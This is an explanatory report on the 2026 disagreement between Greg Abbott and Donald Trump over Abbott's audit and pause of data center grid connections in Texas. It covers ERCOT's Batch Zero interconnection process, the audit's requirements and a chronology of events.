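# The disagreement between Greg Abbott and Donald Trump over slowing data centers in Texas

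## The Texas power grid, its data centers and the events of 2026

On August 3, 2026, Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, told state regulators to stop approving data centers for connection to the power grid until they had audited the projects. Four days later, Punchbowl News published an interview in which President Donald Trump said that Texas was "against data centers" and called this "a big mistake". Dallas Observer's *Abbott and Trump disagree on data centers* describes the remark as rare because the two men had been closely aligned for years on issues such as immigration and election security. On November 3, Abbott lost his bid for reelection to the Democrat Gina Hinojosa. She had spent the last weeks of the campaign calling for a statewide moratorium, according to *Texas data centers face uncertain future after Hinojosa wins governor’s race* (Kearney and Crooks, 2026).

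Much of the argument is about data centers that have not been built yet and the procedure for connecting them to the grid, which few people outside the power industry have had reason to learn.

### Why AI data centers draw so much power

A data center is a building that houses computer servers, storage drives and the equipment that keeps them running. Older and smaller ones handle email, bank transactions, streaming video and cloud files. The newer ones, which the industry calls hyperscale, also carry out the calculations behind AI assistants. According to The Texas Tribune (2026), operators intend these sites to run without interruption, which takes immense amounts of power.

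Computers run on transistors, tiny switches that flip on and off, and an AI system has to flip far more of them to answer a question than older software does. More switches require more computers and more buildings, according to Texas Standard's *Data centers are being built across Texas every day*. The servers also give off heat, and the equipment that removes it uses more electricity. Some of the cooling systems that save the most water use the most power.

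Megawatts (MW) measure the rate at which a customer draws electricity, and 1,000 MW make a gigawatt (GW). In *An unprecedented data center boom means new challenges for Texas*, Foxhall, Mahajan and Ford (2026) report that former governor Rick Perry's company plans a campus outside Amarillo that could need up to 11,000 MW, as much as 2.75 million homes. At that rate, one gigawatt supplies about 250,000 homes. A campus under construction in Abilene could use up to 1,200 MW, as much as about 300,000 homes, or roughly a third of the households in Houston. The comparison is loose because a household's use rises and falls through the day, while a data center runs around the clock.

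Abilene's 1,200 MW also matches the largest capacity that Foxhall and colleagues found at any operating site in Texas. Among the sites that disclosed their capacity, the average planned data center would need five times as much as the average existing one.

### The grid and its overseers

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs the grid that serves most of the state. It balances supply and demand from minute to minute and runs the market in which generators sell their power, but it owns no power plants. The Public Utility Commission of Texas (PUCT) oversees ERCOT and the utilities that own the power lines.

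Texas has a more independent grid than any other state in the contiguous United States, mostly for legal reasons. The Federal Power Act of 1935 gave federal regulators authority over electricity sold across state lines, and Texas utilities avoided that authority by keeping their lines inside the state. As a result, ERCOT has only small links to neighboring grids, so Texas can import little power in an emergency. State officials also make most decisions about the grid, which is why a governor's letter could halt connections. The governor designates the chair of the PUCT and nominates commissioners as seats open, subject to confirmation by the state Senate. Hinojosa will hold those powers from January 19, 2027, and will be able to rescind or replace Abbott's directives, according to Mesa (2026), in *Greg Abbott lifts Texas data center pause after Gina Hinojosa win*.

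El Paso lies outside ERCOT's territory, and developers have built several large data centers there. A developer anywhere in Texas can also build a power plant on its own site and operate without the grid, at least for a time.

Texans have a particular reason to worry about the grid's reliability. It failed during a winter storm in 2021, and ERCOT cut off power to millions of people.

### What it means to ask for a connection

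A house gets electricity more or less on request, but a data center may need new high-voltage lines, and someone has to work out which ones before it can be switched on. ERCOT classes a customer asking for 75 MW or more as a large load, and one asking for at least 25 MW but less than 75 MW as a medium load. By the ratio above, 75 MW is equivalent to the demand of about 19,000 homes.

Until recently, the developer took its request to the regional utility, which studied whether it had enough infrastructure to supply the project and kept ERCOT informed. Foxhall and colleagues report that this process broke down as requests piled up, because utilities judged each project separately even though all of them would rely on the same grid. In response, ERCOT decided to study large loads in batches, starting with a one-time group called Batch Zero. ERCOT's chief executive, Pablo Vegas, said in early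 June that projects seeking about 100,000 MW in total would qualify for that group, and that ERCOT would review them by April.

The rules that ERCOT's board sent to the PUCT required a developer to pay $50,000 per megawatt requested, and to prove that it had bought or leased its land, before ERCOT would study the project. That is $3.75 million for the smallest large load (75 megawatts) and $50 million for a gigawatt. Charges that large should discourage speculators, which was part of the purpose, because ERCOT wanted a more realistic estimate of how many projects developers would build.

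The study covers power lines and related equipment, but not whether Texas will have enough power plants. ERCOT assumes that other companies will build plants in order to sell power to new customers. For projects that get through the process, the last step is energization, which means final approval and switching on the power supply.

In March, Texas Public Radio (2026) reported an estimate that a developer joining the line then would wait about three years to connect to the grid, which is fast by national standards. Many developers therefore plan to open with their own power plants and connect later, perhaps in 2030 or after.

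The size of the interconnection queue, the line of projects waiting to connect to the grid, is the most quoted number in the dispute. In May the queue held requests for 439 GW. The Texas Tribune reported when Abbott issued his order that by early August it held more than 1,800 projects and 474 GW, over five times the grid's record for peak demand (the most power that all its customers have drawn at one time). About 90 percent of the new requests came from data centers. At 250,000 homes per gigawatt, 474 GW would supply nearly 120 million homes, and Texas has roughly 31 million people. Nobody, including ERCOT, expects developers to build all of the projects.

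### How many data centers Texas has

Texas keeps no register of data centers. Developers commonly use nondisclosure agreements, and ERCOT does not publish detailed information about sites. The Tribune has the best public count, with 335 data centers in operation and at least 248 planned. Its reporters bought data from two industry trackers, Cleanview and Data Center Map, merged them, removed duplicates by hand and added sites from their own reporting. The newspaper published these figures in June and was still using them in August. CBS News' *Is Texas ready for the fast-approaching data center boom?* puts the number in operation above 400. A gap that large is not surprising without an official list, and the Tribune's count has the advantage of a published method.

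Of the planned sites, 86 are in North Texas, 56 in Central Texas and 45 in West Texas. Nearly half of all planned sites would be on unincorporated land, outside any city, compared with 12 percent of existing sites.

Texas is already a large data center market, but its lead over other states is in planned rather than operating capacity. *Greg Abbott turned from data center ‘epicenter’ booster to skeptic* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites an analysis of Cleanview's data by Torsten Sløk, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, which found roughly 100 GW of planned capacity in Texas, more than in the next two states, Virginia and Utah, combined. That is about a fifth of the capacity in ERCOT's queue, because Cleanview tries to count only projects that have got further than a request. Virginia still leads in operating capacity, with 17 GW. Texas also ranks second to Virginia in operating sites,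 according to a Pew Research Center study cited in *Texas hits brakes on data centers* (Bickerton, 2026). The same article cites a CNN estimate that a quarter of the country's planned AI building will take place in Texas.

### The welcome, and the first law

Texas had sought data centers for a decade. In 2015 Abbott signed House Bill 2712, which exempts qualifying large data centers from sales and use tax on eligible purchases for 20 years. Developers also found cheap land, available power, fiber-optic lines and few local restrictions. They could get air pollution permits for their power plants faster than in other states.

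Abbott promoted the boom in person. In September 2025 he told an investor summit that Texas had to diversify its economy with nontraditional industries. OpenAI was then planning to spend $400 billion with Oracle and SoftBank on Stargate, a national network of data centers, and had opened the first campus in Abilene. Abbott hinted that Texas would soon announce AI investments that could be even bigger, according to The Real Deal's *Abbott opens arms to data centers, teases big AI investment*. He also noted that Texas generated 12 percent of the nation's electricity, more than any other state. That same year he said that Texas would be the "centerpiece for AI data centers". FOX 26 Houston's *Hinojosa urges Gov. Abbott to pause new data centers until lawmakers act* later contrasted that statement with his change of tone. In November 2025 he joined Google executives to announce the company's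 $40 billion investment in the state, and called Texas the "epicenter of AI development".

Other Republicans had shown unease well before that. In June 2024, after ERCOT forecast a sharp rise in demand, state senator Charles Schwertner, chair of the Business and Commerce Committee, told The Texas Tribune (2025) that new generation should come first. But he added that the state might eventually have to discuss which customers to prioritize, and that families, homes and businesses mattered most. Lieutenant Governor Dan Patrick wrote that month that the Legislature should "take a close look" at data centers and cryptocurrency mines.

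In 2025, the Legislature passed Senate Bill 6, the state law on large loads. It applies to customers asking for 75 MW or more and requires the PUCT to set standards for connecting them. It also allows ERCOT to direct large data centers with backup power to use less grid power in an emergency. In a repeat of the 2021 storm, those data centers could run on their own generators, leaving more of the grid's power for households. Abbott's actions in 2026 were in addition to this law.

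### Chronology, May to December 2026

The Legislature holds its regular sessions in odd-numbered years, and the next one opens on January 12, 2027. During 2026 the state therefore dealt with data centers through governor's letters and agency decisions. Two of the agencies are the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality (TCEQ), which issues permits for air pollution and for stormwater runoff from construction sites, and the Texas Water Development Board, which plans the state's water supply. Most of the dates from September onward come from Mesa.

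- May 12: Hill County commissioners voted 3–2 for a one-year pause on new data centers in unincorporated areas, by the account that Acts Social carried. They rescinded it a month later, after a developer sued for $100 million.
- Early June: ERCOT's board voted to study large connection requests in batches. The PUCT approved the Batch Zero rules later that month.
- June 10: Abbott told the PUCT and ERCOT to shield household bills from data center costs (the June directive), a letter that Law360's *Abbott Wants Ratepayer Protections From Data Center Costs* covered.
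- June: San Marcos became the first Texas city to ban data centers.
- June 30: At a campaign stop in Bullard, Abbott called for keeping AI data centers out of rural neighborhoods and for ending their tax break.
- July: Hinojosa called for a halt to new approvals until the Legislature passed new laws. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, issued the first statewide moratorium in the country.
- July 17: The PUCT's chair, Thomas Gleeson, answered the June directive and asked the Legislature for more authority over the industry.
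- August 3: Abbott ordered the audit and the pause in grid approvals (the August directive). ERCOT postponed the Batch Zero study.
- August 7: Punchbowl News published Trump's criticism.
- August 14: ERCOT officials told the PUCT that the audit would cover about 250 to 300 projects, with 200 GW of future demand, according to ABC13 Houston's *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data centers* (2026).
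- August 20: ERCOT said that it aimed to finish by December, as Walton (2026), in *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December*, reported.
- August 23: Abbott told ABC News that the industry had brought the backlash on itself.
- September 14: The survey for the audit had grown to more than 400 data centers, according to Weber (2026), in *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers*.
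- September 21: Abbott ordered the TCEQ to issue no permits to data center projects until ERCOT and the Water Development Board had finished their reviews.
- October 20: Two advocacy groups, Public Citizen and FracTracker Alliance, identified 35 permitting actions that regulators had taken despite the order, as Baddour (2026), in *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott's Pause, Report Finds*, described. The TCEQ suspended 17 construction approvals and shut down its electronic filing system.
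- November 3: Hinojosa defeated Abbott, with 56 percent of the vote in the election-night count that Radcliffe (2026), in *Gina Hinojosa beats Greg Abbott, delivering Democrats' Texas dream*, gave.
- November 5: ERCOT told the PUCT that 433 of 465 projects had answered its questions.
- November 13: Abbott's office notified the TCEQ that ERCOT had finished gathering information on community impacts.
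- November 16: By this date the TCEQ was issuing environmental permits again. The Gilmer Mirror's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* (2026) quotes the agency as returning to its "normal permit review process". The pause in grid approvals rested on the separate August directive.
- December 10: ERCOT plans to report its full findings to the PUCT.
- December 17: The PUCT plans to discuss the findings at an open meeting.

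## What Trump and Abbott each said, and where they conflict

Trump and Abbott argued through interviews, a spokesman and social media posts, nearly all in August 2026. They often didn't address each other's arguments. Trump mostly talked about whether communities should want data centers, and Abbott about what companies had to do before connecting to the power grid.

### Trump's interview with Punchbowl News

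In an interview released by Punchbowl News on Friday, August 7, and quoted at length in The Texas Tribune, Trump said he had seen "the other day" that Texas was "sort of" against data centers. He called this "a mistake", though he added that he was "not taking positions". He said other communities wanted data centers, and that a community that wants one can expect a lot of money. He also said that refusing them was a mistake for Texas "in the sense that it could be bigger than oil".

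Some outlets quoted Trump as saying "a big mistake", but the Tribune's text has "a mistake" three times and no "big". His words "not taking positions" leave it unclear whether he wanted Abbott to lift the pause or was only predicting that Texas would lose money to other places. *Trump calls Texas’ data center crackdown a ‘mistake’* (Webb, 2026) notes that he did not mention Abbott by name. His premise was also imprecise, since Abbott had halted grid approvals until an audit was done and had not turned the industry away.

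Trump's other arguments were about the country as a whole. According to The Next Web's *‘Data centres could be bigger than oil’*, he said that the United States could not let China win at AI, and that cheap energy would decide the race. To relieve the strain on the grid, he proposed letting data centers build their own power plants, with fast approvals, and sell the surplus electricity. He falsely claimed that a data center can need more electricity than the entire nation uses, when no site comes close, and he said without evidence that China was paying for the campaign against data centers.

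Trump also said in the interview, "If I were governor, I would want data centers so badly", and then, "I'll cut taxes." Benzinga's *Trump Says Data Centers Could Be Bigger Than Oil* (2026) took this as advice to attract the industry with lower taxes, which would conflict with Abbott's call to end the data center tax break. But Trump may have meant that revenue from data centers would let a governor cut everyone else's taxes. Later in August he promised "far lower taxes" to communities that accepted data centers, which fits the second reading better.

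### Abbott's replies

Abbott's spokesman, Andrew Mahaleris, responded the day the interview came out. "Simply put, Texans must come first," he told reporters. He said that fewer than 10 percent of data centers had responded when the state asked how much power and water they used, and that the pause would make them supply the information regulators needed. He also cited a projected rise in peak demand of more than 500 percent, a figure based on requests for power rather than finished buildings.

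Mahaleris did not dispute the point about money in that reply. He defended the pause as a way to get answers from companies that had ignored the state, and later events support him on this narrow point. By November 5, 433 of the 465 projects in ERCOT's survey had responded. This response rate and the earlier one may not cover the same companies, but a developer has a much stronger reason to answer a survey when it can lose a grid connection by ignoring it.

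Abbott himself then told Fox News about the "guardrails" he had set up to protect local communities, in a segment the network titled *Gov Abbott DEFENDS data center pause despite Trump's criticism*. He also repeated the figure of fewer than 10 percent on *Fox News Sunday*, according to Axios' *Data centers "dug their own grave," says Texas Gov. Greg Abbott*.

His fullest account came on August 23, in an interview with Jonathan Karl of ABC News. Key (2026) quotes the four conditions that Abbott said every data center would have to meet:

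- It must disclose how much water it wants and show that it is not taking water from communities that need it.
- It must not take power that the Texas grid needs.
- It must lower the cost of electricity for consumers.
- It must not disturb neighborhoods or rural communities.

The third condition is demanding because, by Abbott's wording, a data center that paid all of its own costs and left household bills unchanged would still not meet it.

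Abbott blamed the companies for the public's anger. He said they "pop up in places that nobody ever heard of" without having worked with the state or local governments, and so had "dug their own grave" and got "the backlash they deserve". He said anyone who wanted to operate a data center in Texas would "have to first get the approval of those in local communities". His spokesman promised nothing that strong when replying to Trump, and did not mention local approval.

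Karl tested it with an example. State environmental regulators had taken 20 days to approve an application to power a huge data center that Meta was building in El Paso. Abbott replied that the approval was local, and that under current law a company needs the state's permission only to plug into the grid later, not to begin a data center. He added that El Paso is outside ERCOT's territory, so even that check did not apply right away. *Greg Abbott says data center developers ‘dug their own grave’* (Washington Examiner, 2026) reports the exchange. Abbott was right about the grid, but he did not address the state permit Karl had asked about. Four weeks later Abbott ordered the same regulators, the TCEQ, to stop issuing permits to data center projects.

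### Trump's remarks hardened

In the week before the ABC interview, Trump told cryptocurrency executives at the White House that if he were a mayor or a governor he would "absolutely want" a data center, for the jobs and the taxes. He conceded that the industry needed "a little public relations help". When *Trump oblivious to voter fury about data centers* (Bedayn, Levy and Bauer, 2026) reported the remark, Abbott's office responded with nearly the same statement as before, but mentioned the water supply as well as the grid.

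Trump had also recorded a radio interview with his former lawyer, Michael Cohen, which aired in full the same Sunday Abbott appeared on ABC. "Communities that don't take a data center, they're making a mistake," Trump said, and added that data centers were not taking power from the grid because "they're making their own power plants". Axios' *Trump says communities that oppose data centers are "making a mistake"* (2026) corrected the claim about power, reporting that some developers are building plants to supply their sites directly, while others will draw on the grid.

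Trump went further on August 31, writing on Truth Social that the only reason for a community not to want data centers was if it wanted "to end up being backwards and poor". He said those who wanted to be rich should "let Data Reign", and that if Americans killed "the Golden Goose", they would have only themselves to blame. Axios' *Let data reign* (2026) reported that the post drew rare frustration from Trump's followers, nine weeks before the midterm elections, while Republican candidates were trying to get away from the subject. James Henson, who directs the Texas Politics Project at the University of Texas at Austin, had already told Bedayn and colleagues that the White House seemed "tone deaf at best".

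Within a month, Trump went from "not taking positions" to insulting places that rejected data centers. But he never proposed taking that choice away from them, which matters for what he and Abbott disagree about.

Abbott held his position and, three weeks after the "backwards and poor" post, extended the halt on grid approvals to environmental permits as well. As of early December, there was no known reconciliation between the two men or federal action against the pause, although either man may have addressed the subject again in the last weeks of the campaign.

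### What Trump did in office, and what he said to New York

In July 2025 Trump signed an executive order to speed up federal permits for data centers. The order put the Secretary of Commerce in charge of offering loans, grants and tax incentives to qualifying projects, including data centers that need more than 100 MW of new power, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025). In July 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency made it easier to build power plants for data centers by issuing guidance that plants with no connection to the public grid fall outside the Acid Rain Program, which limits pollution from power stations.

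None of this gives Trump a way to lift the pause, because his policy speeds up federal approvals and Abbott stopped a state one. The consultancy MultiState, which tracks state legislation, says the 2025 order does not override state permits, zoning or utility regulation, and that delays in connecting to the grid are largely outside its scope. Trump has also tried to stop states from regulating AI, but his executive order on that subject left data center zoning to the states, as The Next Web's *Trump calls New York’s data centre pause a ‘terrible decision’* (2026) noted.

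Trump's quarrel with New York came before his disagreement with Abbott and was much harsher. On July 14 Kathy Hochul, New York's Democratic governor, halted construction of new data centers drawing 50 MW or more. The halt would last up to a year while officials wrote environmental standards. The next day Trump called this "a terrible decision", said Hochul had made it "for political reasons" and told the state to change its policy "IMMEDIATELY". He called the taxes and jobs "LIQUID GOLD", and Hochul replied that if data centers were liquid gold, New Yorkers deserved "more than scraps". Trump also wrote that other states were now seeking the companies, and E&E News' *Trump knocks Hochul’s data center moratorium* quotes him naming Alabama, Florida, Texas and Arizona.

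Less than three weeks later, Abbott ordered a pause in Texas. Trump made the same economic argument against it, but his criticism was mild by his standards. In the Punchbowl interview, he did not accuse Abbott of playing politics or demand a reversal. This may be partly because Hochul stopped construction, while Abbott stopped only grid approvals. Party probably mattered too, since Abbott was a Republican ally three months from an election.

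### Whether Texas should have data centers

Trump and Abbott mostly agree that Texas should have data centers. Abbott had courted the industry for years, and in his announcement of the audit, *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026), he threatened to deny a connection only to projects that fail to comply with the regulators' requirements. This suggests he still wanted data centers built, on certain conditions. Trump spoke of Texas saying "no to data centers", but Abbott had no such policy.

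Abbott and Trump disagree about where data centers should go. Abbott wants to keep them out of rural neighborhoods. Many of the planned sites in Texas are in rural, unincorporated areas, so a strict version of that rule could exclude a lot of them. Trump makes no such exception, and according to his August 31 post, any community that turns down a data center is choosing to be poor.

Trump and Abbott also judge the harm of delay differently. Trump describes AI as a race in which "whoever wins" takes everything, so in his view losing a few months in Texas hurts the whole country. Abbott's answers were about water, power and neighborhoods. Taking a few months to check those would do Texas little harm if developers waited, but neither man offered evidence on whether they would.

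### On what conditions

On July 23, eleven days before he ordered the pause, Abbott and 22 other Republican governors signed Trump's Ratepayer Protection Pledge, as Boak (2026) reported in *Trump expands pledge aimed at shielding consumers from energy cost hikes*. The pledge, which technology companies had signed in March, is a voluntary promise to protect household bills from the cost of data centers. At the ceremony, Trump said that electricity bills "will actually come down" because data centers would have power left over to put into the grid. Abbott's demand on ABC that data centers lower the cost of electricity would require roughly what Trump promised.

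Trump and Abbott conflict over enforcement and timing. Trump relies on a pledge that nobody can enforce, and lets construction go ahead before it is clear whether the companies will keep it. Abbott wants proof before data centers are connected. Texas would also check things that Trump's policy leaves out. The 2025 order does not cover data centers' water use, for example, which Abbott put first on his list.

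Trump's remarks about power plants weaken his own complaint. If data centers generated all their own electricity, a pause in grid approvals would barely affect them. ERCOT's long queue shows that they do want grid connections. But many developers plan to connect only after they open, so the pause may have been less of an obstacle in August than it would become in a few years.

Some of the companies that Trump was defending, including Meta and OpenAI, agreed to follow Abbott's terms, according to EnergyCapitalHTX's *Meta and OpenAI agree to follow Texas’ new standards for data centers*. This is weak evidence against the idea that conditions alone would drive the industry out of Texas. Companies risk little by agreeing to a standard before anyone has enforced it, and Meta's El Paso site did not need ERCOT's approval anyway.

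### Who decides

Trump and Abbott both appeal to local choice, and each expects it to support his position. Trump talked to Punchbowl News about places that want data centers and the money they can expect. Abbott, with angry towns in mind, told ABC that companies must get local approval first.

Neither Trump nor Abbott has given communities the decision. Trump has no authority over zoning in Texas, but he has used his position to tell communities what to choose. Abbott's promise of local approval has no clear basis in law. Suzanne Bellsnyder, a Texas journalist, pointed out that the state gives communities no power to approve or reject a data center, and that Abbott's written plan only tells regulators to consider the effects on communities. The Next Web's *Trump says refusing a data centre is a mistake. Abbott disagrees*, which reported Bellsnyder's point, added that Abbott had not said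 what local approval would consist of. Abbott moved the decision to the state level, using the grid connection as his means of control, which affects towns that want a data center as much as those that do not.

### A willing town and an unwilling county

Suppose a town invites a 500 MW data center, and the grid has little power to spare on a freezing morning. Trump would say to build it, because the town wants it and the money will go elsewhere if Texas refuses. Abbott would hold the project back under his second condition, whatever the town thought. Abbott's argument is stronger if the data center relies on the grid, because a shortage would affect customers all over ERCOT's territory, and the town cannot consent on their behalf. Trump could have replied that ERCOT can use its emergency powers under Senate Bill 6 to move the data center onto backup power, though this would help only if the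 data center has backup power and it works.

The disagreement over electricity nearly disappears when a developer builds its own power plant, because Trump gets his data center and Abbott's grid is no worse off. *President Trump's Ratepayer Protection Pledge Secures American AI Dominance, Protects Consumers* (2026), from the White House, describes a Texas example, a new 900 MW campus in Abilene that its developer, Crusoe, is powering entirely with on-site gas generation and batteries. Abbott's August directive alone would have let such a project go ahead without a grid connection. But a new gas plant needs an air permit, and Abbott's second order held up those permits from September 21 until the TCEQ resumed issuing them in November, so during those weeks he was holding back even the kind of project that Trump had offered as the solution.

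The other case is a county that objects to a data center the grid can easily carry. Trump would call the county's choice a mistake, but nothing in his policy would overrule it, and he says another community would be glad of the money. Abbott's comments on ABC put him on the county's side, but his written orders give it less support. If the project passes the audit and the grid has room, regulators would weigh the county's objection as one factor among others, and the developer may well get its connection.

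Two Texas counties show how much depends on the governor. In Henderson County, a developer dropped its plan to acquire land after Abbott called for a ban on data centers in rural neighborhoods, and both Abbott and a county commissioner celebrated, according to The Daily Signal's *Abbott Orders Audit of Texas Data Centers, Pausing Future Grid Connections* (2026). No law had forced the developer to withdraw. Hill County's commissioners held a formal vote but backed down after a developer sued.

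## What Abbott's order stopped and how the audit works

The August directive was a letter to Thomas Gleeson at the PUCT and Pablo Vegas at ERCOT. Reporters and lawyers have called it an audit, a pause and a moratorium, but these words mean different things. An audit checks what developers have told the state against evidence. A pause temporarily halts approvals, in this case for connecting to the grid. A moratorium is a general ban on new projects, such as the one Kathy Hochul imposed on data center construction in New York.

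Abbott ordered regulators to finish an audit before any data center project moved forward, which created a pause. Utility Dive (2026) reported that he had called for a moratorium on new connections. *What Governor Abbott's Data Center Audit Directive Means for ERCOT* (2026), a Gibson Dunn client memo, more accurately describes the directive as "not a moratorium on data center development". During the audit, a developer could still buy land, put up buildings and install servers, but could not get permission to start drawing power from the grid. That restriction was about as bad as a ban, though, for a company with a finished building and no power plant of its own.

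Abbott set no deadline in the letter. On August 14 ERCOT officials expected the work to take several months but less than nine, according to Gibson Dunn. Six days later they set a target of December 10.

### The questions Abbott wanted answered

The Office of the Texas Governor described the audit as covering all data centers "advancing through ERCOT’s interconnection process". Abbott told regulators to collect five kinds of information from each project:

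- **Public money:** any tax incentives, grants, abatements or other state and local help that the project receives or expects.
- **Power:** how much electricity it will use over a year and at its peak, and what progress it has made toward on-site generation or other ways of drawing less from the grid.
- **Water:** how much it will use over a year and at its peak, where the water will come from, whether the site will reuse it, and what kind of cooling system it will have.
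- **Effects on neighbors:** what the developer is doing about noise, light, traffic, distance from other properties and coordination with emergency services.
- **Ownership:** who owns and controls the project. Abbott did not specify how much detail about corporate structure he wanted.

Abbott set no limits for these questions, such as how much water a data center may use or how close it may be to the nearest house. His threat to deny a grid connection applies to projects that break the requirements of the PUCT, ERCOT or state law. A developer could therefore report truthfully that its site would draw heavily on a small town's wells, and that answer alone would not keep the site off the grid unless regulators wrote a new standard. Three weeks later, Abbott described much stricter conditions to ABC.

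### How ERCOT planned to run Batch Zero

Most of the audit concerns Batch Zero. When the letter arrived, developers had just submitted their paperwork, and ERCOT was four days away from telling them their status.

Utilities had been judging projects one at a time and often had to repeat their studies. In a batch, ERCOT puts all qualifying projects into one model of the grid and works out how much power each can have. When the PUCT approved the rules on June 18, ERCOT (2026) described itself as the first grid operator in the country to assess large customers this way.

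To be eligible, a project had to be a large load, or an expansion that would add at least 75 MW to an existing site. Under the rules in ERCOT's *PUCT Report* (2026), utilities had until July 24 to submit the paperwork for each project. Most developers that had not yet connected had to prove their claim to the land and post financial security. They also had to disclose any substantially similar requests they had made, because a company considering several sites for one data center can appear in the queue several times.

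The $50,000 per megawatt is security, so a developer doesn't have to provide it in cash. The developer can instead use a letter of credit from a highly rated bank or a guarantee from a parent company with an investment-grade credit rating. Some projects that need no further study owe a different amount, based on the cost of the new lines they require, and a few owe nothing.

ERCOT then classifies some projects as "base load," which means it treats their demand as settled and does not study them again. In Batch Zero, these are large customers that are already running, projects that had qualified for one of ERCOT's regular stability checks by May 1, and some projects in a 2024 plan for new power lines in the Permian Basin, the oil region of West Texas. Engineers normally use "base load" to mean the minimum demand that a grid has to meet at all hours.

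An unbuilt project can also count as base load if it has valid studies and its developer has made serious commitments. For example, the developer might show that it has ordered all the equipment that takes at least 18 months to arrive, authorized construction of the grid connection, and found a customer for at least five years. It might instead show that it has every local approval it needs and binding contracts for the buildings and the substation. If the project needs no local approval, the developer can swear to that and explain why.

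A "studied load" is a project that qualifies for Batch Zero but still needs ERCOT to determine whether the lines can carry it. An option to buy or lease the land is enough for this class, but the developer must post the full $50,000 per megawatt and cannot plan to switch on before January 1, 2028. Projects that fit neither class wait for a later study. ERCOT expects to open applications for the next group, Batch 1, in summer 2027.

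ERCOT adds the studied loads to a model of the transmission network for each year from 2028 to 2032. ERCOT's *Batch Zero Interconnection Study Scope* (2026) lists the study conditions as a summer peak, a period with no solar power, and a fall peak that allows for maintenance. Where the new demand would overload a line, engineers look for an upgrade that would prevent the overload. ERCOT then gives each project an allocation, the number of megawatts it can reliably draw in each year.

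An allocation cannot fall from one year to the next. A developer requesting more than 100 MW for an ordinary project also gets nothing in any year when the grid could supply less than 100 MW of it. Suppose a developer wants 400 MW, and the grid could supply 80 MW of that in 2028, 300 MW in 2029, 250 MW in 2030 and all 400 MW from 2031. ERCOT would cut the 2029 figure to 250 MW to match 2030, and the 2028 figure to zero. The developer would wait until 2029 for its first 250 MW and until 2031 for the rest.

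The rules required ERCOT to send its study results to the utilities by April 9, 2027. Developers would then have about a month to sign connection agreements. ERCOT would refine the study and produce a statewide plan for new lines, which it expected to publish in the fall.

A project "in the queue" can therefore be at one of several very different stages. Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test* lists them in order as requested, qualified, studied, contracted, allocated and energized. Even a contract does not guarantee a start date, because the utility may not have the resources ready in time.

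### What the directive changed

ERCOT told developers on the afternoon of August 3, in its *Update Regarding Batch Zero Timelines and Processes* (2026), that they would not get their classifications by August 7 as planned. It also stopped approving energization for large data centers and for large cryptocurrency mines, which the governor's announcement had not mentioned.

Before Abbott's order, the Batch Zero rules already let ERCOT demand proof of developers' sworn statements, check whether their sites were ready, and remove projects whose statements were false. ERCOT had until April 9, 2027 to do so, and had planned to make the checks after issuing the classifications. Chad Seely, ERCOT's general counsel, said Abbott's letter moved verification "to the front of the line" (Cobler, 2026, *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data center proposals*).

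There is a reasonable case for checking first, because a 1,000 MW project that nobody will build takes up line capacity in the model that nearby projects could have used, and ERCOT may then recommend upgrades that Texas doesn't need. However, ERCOT had already planned to account for dropouts by refining the study after it learned which developers had signed agreements. Checking first should make the early results more accurate, but the study will start later.

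It is still unclear how late the study will be. ERCOT did not formally ask to move the April deadline, saying it did not yet know how the audit would affect the study. But at the August 20 meeting, Seely said, "We will not have the study done by April 9, 2027," according to Utility Dive. He did not have a new date. Julien Dumoulin-Smith, an analyst at the investment bank Jefferies, thought the Legislature's session could cause further delay.

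The directive also disrupted ERCOT's planning. ERCOT had expected to finish its long-term demand forecast by mid-August, but the forecast relies on the base load classifications. ERCOT's grid reliability assessment relies on that forecast, and ERCOT warned that its December report on generating capacity could also be late. Texas uses these documents to judge whether the grid can handle the growth that worried Abbott. ERCOT argued that basing the forecast on verified projects would make it more accurate.

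The PUCT eased some of the damage to developers on August 20. ERCOT's *PUC Approval of Good Cause Exceptions Relating To Batch Zero Process* (2026) lists three requests that the commission granted. The most important for projects nearing completion concerned the quarterly stability assessment, which tests whether the grid will stay steady as new power plants and large customers join it. A large customer must be included in one of these assessments before it can switch on, and for the next few rounds it needed a final base load classification to be included.

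The PUCT let ERCOT use conditional classifications instead. Without that change, six projects (1,959 MW) expected to start in early 2027 would have missed their dates because of a step that ERCOT had postponed. Another 17 projects (6,874 MW) that might start in the second quarter could have missed theirs for the same reason.

### Checking that projects are real

ERCOT divided the audit into an eligibility verification and a community impact review, each with its own report. Under the plan that ERCOT (2026) presented to the PUCT on August 20, the verification covers every large load, data center or not, that has a conditional place in Batch Zero and has not yet been switched on. Officials had estimated 250 to 300 projects with about 200 GW of demand, twice what Vegas had expected to qualify in June. The verification leaves out about 1,500 other projects in the queue, which could not have moved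 forward before a later batch anyway.

Before the audit, ERCOT relied heavily on attestations, which are sworn and notarized statements. Developers had to send documents to prove their claim to the land, but for several other requirements their word was enough. ERCOT's plan lists the kinds of evidence that it could now request:

| What the developer swore | Evidence that ERCOT could request |
|---|---|
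| It has ordered the equipment that takes longest to arrive | Purchase orders and delivery schedules |
| It has authorized work on the grid connection | A document ordering the utility to build the facilities |
| It has a customer for the site | A binding contract, or a retail electricity agreement if the developer will use the power itself |
| It has the local approvals it needs | Permits, orders or resolutions |
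| It has hired builders | Construction contracts and the substation contractor's license |

Each developer has to prove only what its own route into Batch Zero required. ERCOT can also ask for bank statements and letters of credit to confirm the financial security, and for company charts to confirm which companies are related.

ERCOT planned to inspect in person some of the base load sites with requested start dates before April 1, 2027. An inspection is a crude test, but it should quickly show whether the walls are up at a data center that is supposed to open within months.

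When the evidence does not match a sworn statement, ERCOT has to tell the developer through its utility and give the developer a "reasonable opportunity" to explain. The rules do not define how long that is. ERCOT disqualifies the project from Batch Zero if it finds the statement was false in some important respect, or if the developer does not respond in time.

Abbott's announcement said that projects breaking the rules "must be denied connection to the Texas grid". Under the Batch Zero rules, a disqualified project cannot switch on until it has gone through a later study. It might apply again with Batch 1 in summer 2027, so the penalty is a delay that could easily run past a year, not a permanent ban. That delay is expensive for a company that has ordered its equipment.

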